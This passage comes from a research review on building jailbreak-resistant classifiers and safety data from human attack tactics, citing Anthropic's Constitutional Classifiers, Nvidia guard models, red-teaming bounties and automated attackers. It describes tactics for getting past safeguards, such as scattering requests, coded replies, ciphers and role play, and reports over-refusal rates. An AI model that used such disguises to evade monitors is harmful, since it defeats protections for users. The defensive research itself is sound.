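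The Moonshot team also noticed that some prompts lost their original meaning after several rounds of rewriting. A model can then pass because the prompt is no longer harmful. The same drift could affect training data, so the judge has to recognise when a rewritten prompt no longer contains the human-written request.

### Nvidia's fuller disclosures

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard classifier from the chipmaker Nvidia that reads both text and images. The report lists the classifier's sources of training data in rough order of volume, with human-labeled examples that include images first and synthetic examples last. The synthetic examples are jailbreak variants, rare policy violations and refusals, which Nvidia makes with an eight-stage process that runs from collecting seeds to labeling the results.

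Nvidia has released the classifier, the generation pipeline and much of the training data, though licensing and privacy rules prevented it from releasing everything. Outsiders could therefore retrain the classifier without the synthetic jailbreaks. The main results compare the finished classifier with its competitors, not with a version trained without those jailbreaks. Nvidia's classifier averages an F1 score of 0.85 for prompts on three text benchmarks, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3Guard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this openness could help attackers design jailbreaks, which may be one reason other companies disclose less.

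Two reports on Nvidia's chat models describe how the company prepares training responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes putting unsafe prompts inside safe wrappers so that the model learns to refuse appropriately. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) presents a response policy as the main advance over that model. The policy specifies when to offer help such as a crisis line, when to refuse with a short explanation, and when to answer only the harmless part of a request. For both models, a classifier removes unsafe responses. Better responses can make training more effective, but they don't add new attacks to the training data.

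### Rules and tactics in Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field, so an attacker can use them at every step of a long project. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the chatbot's reply while the chatbot is writing it and can cut it off partway.

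The training data begins with a constitution, a list of rules about forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes making and dispersing certain agents, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model trained without refusals writes questions about every subject on the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that still appear.

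At this stage, people have decided what the classifiers should block, but the data doesn't yet contain any human attack tactics. The team adds them when it transforms the texts. Some transformations only translate or paraphrase, while others apply known jailbreaking techniques, and the team can apply several to one text. A transformation that works like a fixed template preserves the human tactic exactly, because no generator has to recreate it from a description.

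The team also automates red teaming. A model without refusals reads descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks, using forbidden questions from the first stage. For a long attack, it first outlines the conversation and then fills in each part. Successful attacks go into a pool, and the team can show the model some of them as examples in later attempts.

Human knowledge of attacks also reaches the input classifier through the fixed set of instructions that surrounds every text it receives. The published version warns that a harmful request may be hidden in a mass of harmless text, in role play or behind substituted words. It also requires the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the cipher contains, which in effect turns one family of tactics into a rule.

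| Part of the system | From rules about subjects | From human attack tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The subjects, both harmful and harmless | Nothing |
| Transformations | The texts to be transformed | Known jailbreaking techniques, used alongside translation and paraphrase |
| Automated red teaming | The forbidden questions | Descriptions of known techniques |
| Instructions to the input classifier | The definition of harm | Warnings about disguises, and the ban on ciphers |

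The training data also includes ordinary harmless text.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. About 800 people applied and 405 were invited. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Using usage logs and surveys, they estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because they calibrated it partly with participants' own reports of their time.

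Each participant tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also learn which answers had passed and resubmit once. A real attacker without expertise would not get this feedback.

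Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions at the required level of detail. Nine reports answered more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

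Participants in these new human attacks tried role play, encodings, text inside images, gradual escalation and splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces. Some used other language models to help.

Participants with the best reports mostly used two simpler methods. They reworded a question until it seemed harmless, or got the chatbot to write answers so long that they earned points from the grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants were exploiting the grading more than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers would have had little practical use. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks such as many-shot prompting. One would hope for this result after training on known techniques, but a strict filter might have stopped those jailbreaks without such training.

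The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If refusals were independent, ten ordinary messages in a row would all get through only 0.3% of the time (0.56¹⁰). This is a rough illustration, because refusals are not independent and attackers can try again. But a filter that refuses so much ordinary traffic will also stop many attackers, even if it has learned nothing about their tactics.

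Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries to see what each layer of protection added:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Without safety training | about 16% |
| With ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| With the input classifier as well | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only 16% of the queries, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them. The two classifiers together removed most of those successes. This comparison isolates the effect of the classifiers, but the table has no row for a classifier trained without known jailbreaking techniques.

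### A version with far fewer refusals

An improved version of the classifiers let even fewer of the replayed attacks through and refused only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. However, participants had developed those attacks against the prototype.

The researchers then built another version that covered only chemical weapons. It used a much longer list of harmless subjects, more training data, more transformations, new thresholds and a smaller model for the classifiers. This version increased the share of refused Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

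Refusals were more common on related subjects. In conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of messages that the chatbot would have answered. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

To test resistance, the team assembled jailbreaks from known strategies, weaknesses that its own red teamers had found, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only techniques missing from the training transformations, including some that were entirely new and some designed to get past classifiers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the chatbot alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers.

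This is encouraging evidence that the protection extends beyond the exact techniques in the training data, but the test was automated. The researchers also set the thresholds to catch as many of their jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms, which may have slightly favored the classifiers. The output classifier did better on the held-out techniques than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar techniques confused the chatbot into giving strange answers, which were easier to spot.

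### Which parts of the data helped

The paper includes several experiments on the training data, and two of them bear directly on the use of human tactics.

In the first, the researchers varied the number of transformations and compared how many attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. More transformations generally led to better detection. They used only a quarter of the usual training data, so the effect might be smaller at full scale. The transformations also mixed jailbreaking techniques with plain translation and paraphrase. The classifiers may have improved because their training included human tactics, or because it included the same harmful content in many forms.

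Automated red teaming had less consistent effects. It improved the prototype, although the researchers don't say by how much. They left it out of the chemical-weapons version because it made the data noisier in preliminary experiments. For each set of attacks, they had also generated a roughly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous topics, but these were too close to the forbidden subjects.

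Many of the generated attacks were poor as well, because they got past the safeguards without getting an answer to the original question. Training on them made the classifiers worse. Training on every attack that drew harmful output caused heavy over-refusal, so the team began comparing each answer with what a model without refusals would write, and kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough. After filtering, the attacks and their harmless counterparts generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

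So this system, at least, did not need a model to write attacks from descriptions of human tactics, since the version with the strong automated results contained none. Known techniques could still enter it through the transformations and the classifier's instructions.

The harmless rules made a larger measured difference. Adding the examples generated from the list of harmless subjects to a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text improved the classifier's robustness by more than 40%. These examples help because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry gives both a high score. To keep false alarms within the limit, the developer has to raise the threshold, and more real attacks then fall below it. Jiang and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when they added harmless look-alikes to WildJailbreak.

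Sharma and colleagues had also tried to train chatbots directly on attacks that had succeeded. The protection did not carry over reliably between settings, such as from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers trained on a broad range of generated content.

### The attacks that got through later

Anthropic continued to pay people to attack its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that worked on a system with separate input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request across a longer, harmless-looking text and had the chatbot reassemble the request. In the other, the attacker made the chatbot disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand the reply without seeing the prompt.

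More training examples could not fully solve the second problem. Suppose a patron tells the library's chatbot to call the murderer "the rose" and the victim "the tulip". The reply might describe a rose crowding out a tulip, and the same sentence could appear in a conversation about gardening. An output classifier that receives only the reply has to give it the same score in both conversations, however many coded replies it has trained on.

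Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It took the kind of input classifier it already knew how to train and had it read whole exchanges, without creating any special training data or training method.

Later versions were mainly attempts to cut costs. One used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final system used a probe for the screening, a very cheap classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity while it writes. The table counts the attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

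| System | Queries by red teamers | Attacks found | Attacks per million queries | Claude traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at that level, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. There was one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The final system also refused far less traffic than the 2025 prototype, so excessive strictness can't explain its resistance.

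The counts are small, though. Even if the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier had been equally strong and each discovery independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 attacks about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards before testing the last two. The new design has a clear technical advantage against disguised replies, but these numbers alone are modest evidence for it.

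The choice of attackers matters too. Paid participants found no attack that got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that adding the rest did not help either. Replacing the training objective and using more of the chatbot's layers as input did make the probe better at catching attacks.

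To compare such designs quickly, the company used about 7,000 human attempts to obtain information about weapons, all by red teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training. This precaution is sensible because a person may reuse the same tricks in many prompts. It also implies that other red teamers' attacks did go into training at some point, although *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the training data as synthetic. The company has not disclosed how much human data it used, so the human contribution to these systems may be larger than the description of the pipeline suggests.

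### Why the results cannot be credited to the seeds

As with WildJailbreak, the missing control is an otherwise identical system trained without the human tactics. Here the control would also need the same refusal rate. Anthropic has not published a human test of such a system.

The other ingredients can also have large effects. The prototype's strict thresholds, the harmless rules and the move to an exchange classifier could each have stopped attacks, and an observer might credit the training tactics instead. Comparing two published systems changes several of these factors at once.

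Running the missing test with people would take many queries because successful attacks are so rare. Suppose the human tactics halve the rate, from 18.7 to 9.35 successful attacks per million queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, red teamers would have to send roughly 2.6 million queries to each version. That is almost four times as many as they sent to the separate classifiers.

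Replaying saved human attacks would be much cheaper. Anthropic could train classifiers with and without the known techniques, adjust both to refuse the same share of ordinary traffic, and test them on the 7,000 attempts from red teamers whose work it had kept out of training. Those red teamers could not adapt to the new classifiers, so a small difference between the two would be hard to interpret, but a large one would be the first direct evidence of how much human tactics add to this kind of system.

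## How the generating model shapes seeded data

In every pipeline so far, a model turns human material into training examples, and its tendencies shape their subject, wording and form. Measuring this effect requires changing the generator or its instructions while holding the rest of the pipeline fixed. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, did this for activation probes, a type of detector. The study examines the step from description to examples more closely than the safety projects do, but it is only an indirect guide to jailbreak data because it does not cover refusal training and its data is not organised by attack tactic.

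### Four generators and two kinds of prompt

An activation probe, like the one that screens traffic in Anthropic's final system, is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. Training the probe does not change the model.

Checkervarty trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of the 14 test sets had a different kind of conversation. The high-stakes tests, for example, included medical records, doctor–patient dialogues and agents using software tools.

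Four generators (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B) wrote the training conversations. A general prompt contained a definition and one handwritten example. A detailed prompt added a paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the tests and specified one kind at a time.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the four generators. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column shows the number of samples after which doubling the data raised AUROC by no more than 0.01.

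| What the probe detects | General prompt, 80 samples | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed prompt, 590 samples | Samples needed with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110–350 |
| Instruction followed | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 |

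For instruction-following, a better description helped about as much as seven times more data. More data from one generator could also lower performance. With the general prompt, Llama's instruction probe scored 0.78 with 80 samples and 0.71 with 590.

No generator was best in every case. On instruction-following with the detailed prompt, Llama was best at 80 samples and DeepSeek at 590, while Nemotron was worst at both sizes. But Llama was the worst generator for harmful replies.

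Checkervarty also tried adversarial rounds. Each generator started with 50 of its own samples and wrote conversations that the probe might misjudge. GPT-5.1 labeled the attempts, and the clear successes joined the training data, each with a slightly edited copy of the opposite class. After ten rounds, the instruction probes improved from 0.74 to 0.79 when the generators knew only the definition, and to 0.87 when they also had the description of the test conversations. The description therefore helped more than the search alone. About 250 adversarial samples worked as well as 170 to 350 samples from the detailed prompt, so attacking the probe saved little data, and no adversarial version beat the best prompted set.

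### What more samples could not fix

Checkervarty sorted the training samples by kind of conversation to find out why instruction-following needs so much data. The first two columns below show how many samples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement on a test. The last column shows how much of that improvement remained without training samples of the same kind as the test.

| What the probe detects | Own kind only | All kinds mixed | Improvement without own kind |
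|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Each kind is easy to learn by itself. Training a probe on one high-stakes kind also helps it detect the others, but the instruction-following kinds don't transfer this way. For example, a probe that has learned to spot unjustified refusals still can't tell when a reply contradicts its source. If jailbreak tactics behave like the instruction-following kinds, training on thousands of variants of known tactics will do little to protect against a tactic missing from the data. Sangfor's results fit this pattern, since most protection against a threat came from the round of training on that threat.

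A simple formula estimates how many times more samples a mixed set needs than a set of just the right kind:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the typical AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If the kinds substitute perfectly for each other, T is 1 and R is 1. If training on one kind doesn't help with the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction-following on real conversations, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the estimate of R is 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 tests with real samples, but on only 8 of the 13 with generated ones. A developer could make the same measurement on tactics before deciding how many variants of each to generate.

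The measurement should use human-written attacks because generated samples make different kinds look more alike than they are. Instruction probes trained on one generated kind scored 0.80 on the other generated kinds but only 0.66 on the real test conversations. For high-stakes situations, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.80. The most likely explanation is that a generator leaves similar patterns in everything it writes, and the probe learns them.

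Generating more data did not close some gaps. For instruction-following, probes trained on generated samples of exactly the right kind levelled off at 0.84, while those trained on real samples reached 1.00, partly because the real samples came from the same sources as the tests. The generators also did not always produce the kinds of conversation requested. An even split would have put about 50 positive examples of each instruction-following kind in a set, but a model that sorted the samples found between one and eight of one kind. The generators may have mostly skipped that kind, or written examples that fitted another kind better.

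### How alike model-written texts are

Liwei Jiang, who led the WildTeaming project, later measured how similar model-written texts are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. With a decoding method that promotes variety, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

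For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In the original data, they found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. The result also casts doubt on the similarity cutoffs that attack pipelines use, since two texts can score above 0.7 without sharing an idea.

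Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas in 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5%, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several. The models could evidently produce unusual ideas, but rarely chose one when they gave a single answer. Nobody has shown that people would do better on this request, and the river is a very old human metaphor too.

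This pattern limits what a developer can gain by using several generators, because mixing them adds variety only when they underuse different tactics. Suppose the book-repair pretext makes up one in 10,000 of the attacks that each of four generators writes. A pool with 1,000 attacks from each has a 33% chance of containing it, the same as 4,000 attacks from one generator. If one of the four instead uses the pretext in 1% of its attacks, the pool will almost certainly include it.

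In Checkervarty's results, combining 50 general-prompt samples from each generator raised the high-stakes score from 0.84 for a single generator to 0.94. Using 590 such samples from any one generator gave a lower score than the pool, so the gain did not come from volume alone. Pooling made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the pool did worse than Llama's samples alone on four of the six tests.

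### Where habits enter a seeded pipeline

The description of an attack determines which of its features reach the generating model, so the model's habits can affect the data as soon as someone writes that description. Checkervarty replaced the detailed prompt with one sentence about the situation and one about each label, written for a single test. On eight of the 14 tests, the resulting probes came within 0.03 of those trained with the detailed prompt. On four, they fell short by 0.08 to 0.23 because the short description had left out the form of the conversation. The list of named tactics also affects the output. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) wrote some of its attacks in other languages because its seeds included this as a disguise, even though its developers had trained it only for English.

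When the instructions specify only a tactic, such as a fictional frame, the generator supplies the characters, setting and opening words, and it tends to repeat the same choices. For example, this repetition left WildJailbreak with thousands of prompts containing "Imagine you are".

Seed2Harvest's team found that all four of its generators refused to write some variants. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, avoided many refusals by choosing a generator with weaker safety training, but they warn that such generators may become harder to find as models get safer. A less restrictive generator still has its own habits, and it can also lose output to formatting errors. In Checkervarty's adversarial rounds, Llama lost about two-thirds of its attempts this way.

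Finally, a model judge filters the data. When Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, the models' ratings matched the human average less well on answers that people disagreed about. People often disagree about disguised requests. Checkervarty's pipeline kept an adversarial example only if the judge's confidence was at least 7 out of 10, which gives cleaner labels but discards ambiguous attacks. AutoRed instead trains a model to predict how many of six small models an attack will work on. This is fast, but it may give low scores to effective attacks that don't resemble earlier successes.

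### Moving away from the seed

AutoRed does not start from human attacks. Its generator receives a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view. Diao and colleagues compared the results with those of methods that disguise an existing request, using two measures based on embeddings. One is the distance between a finished attack and the plain request behind it, and the other is the distance among the finished attacks:

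| Method | Distance from the plain request | Distance among attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| AutoDAN | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| GCG | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.75 | 0.29 |

GPTFuzzer mutates human-written jailbreak templates. Its attacks differ greatly from the original requests, mostly because each request is inside a long template, but they differ much less from one another. CodeChameleon's attacks are even more alike because they all wrap the request in similar code.

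The library could produce the same effect by wrapping each of 1,000 questions about endings in the same long book-repair story. Each prompt would be far from the plain question, but the set would contain only one tactic. A pipeline that reports only the distance between its prompts and their seeds may therefore be measuring the length of the added story.

Distance among attacks is the better measure, but it does not count tactics either. AutoRed's hardest prompts score 0.83 on it, well above the other methods. Yet most of them seem to rely on one approach: a professional asks a realistic technical question that conceals a harmful purpose. The requests come from healthcare (21%), construction (19%), manufacturing (14%) and other fields, so prompts that share a tactic still differ widely in vocabulary.

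Training on AutoRed's prompts gave uneven protection. Diao and colleagues paired 2,000 prompts from AutoRed's medium set, which is less effective than its hard set, with refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these pairs and 7,000 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate fell from 70% to 0.4% for AutoRed's hard set and from 45% to 19% for ReNeLLM, but rose slightly for CodeChameleon, from 2.6% to 3.7%.

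### Do people still find more attacks?

Human seeds are useful partly because automated attackers don't find everything that people find. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues showed that human testers could break defenses that had held against automated attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), at least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual succeeded in 75%, but the search did better than the other two people who attempted every scenario.

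Automation did better in another study. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only about 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled, which could explain some of the gap. In over half of the automated cases, the same person had also attacked the challenge by hand, so they may have come up with the idea themselves and used a script to repeat it.

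In the 2026 comparisons, automated attackers did better than humans. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injection. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a 2025 public contest after removing the human attacks. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human contestants with a single attempt and no access to the target. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks on the target and revise them, succeeded far more often than the contestants.

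Anthropic has built a similar system, Anvil, on its Claude models. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* appears to describe the same result and says the work took no more than 48 hours. In one earlier bounty program, people spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

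So people no longer have a general advantage in getting past a given defense. Success rates don't measure whether people still invent more tactics, though. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* produced no strategy that its researchers recognised as completely new. GPT-Red did find a new one, an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, although another group discovered it independently at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find types of attack that GPT-Red would not.

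### Evidence for the remedies

Giving the generator part of the human attack along with the tactic's name should preserve details that the name leaves out. The nearest evidence comes from another of Checkervarty's experiments. Claude Opus 5 read real conversations from six of the tests and wrote five prompts of about 500 words for each test. The best of the five always matched or beat every earlier generated set. But Claude had read the test conversations, and the generator received Claude's description, not excerpts. The resulting scores also differed by as much as 0.23 among the five prompts for one test, so reading the originals doesn't guarantee a good description. A direct test would be to generate attacks from the same tactics with and without excerpts, then try both sets against new human attacks.

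**Balancing rare tactics.** A rare tactic may need only a modest number of examples, since 7 to 17 samples of a kind of conversation were enough for probes to make half of their improvement on it. WildJailbreak was large enough to include that many, because an even draw from all the mined clusters would have put each tactic in about 65 of its harmful adversarial prompts. However, refusal training may need more examples than a probe does, and a model may learn little about each tactic from a prompt that mixes several. Balancing superficial features looks less promising. Checkervarty balanced the shapes of the conversations in 43 adversarial datasets and found no measurable benefit.

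Varying the target models may diversify attacks more reliably than varying the generators. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker that trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses pushed it to look for attacks specific to each one. Rewording the generator's instructions is easier but does less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five differently worded prompts that asked for originality. The most effective one cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

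**Adding new human attacks.** Old human attacks become less useful as tests. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human attack saved from the 2025 contest, but contestants had written those attacks for earlier models. New ones are still available. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for tactics that work on leading companies' models. The best evidence that adding new attacks helps comes from Sangfor's updates.

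Developers also have to check that the attacks come from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human baseline from crowdworkers, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.
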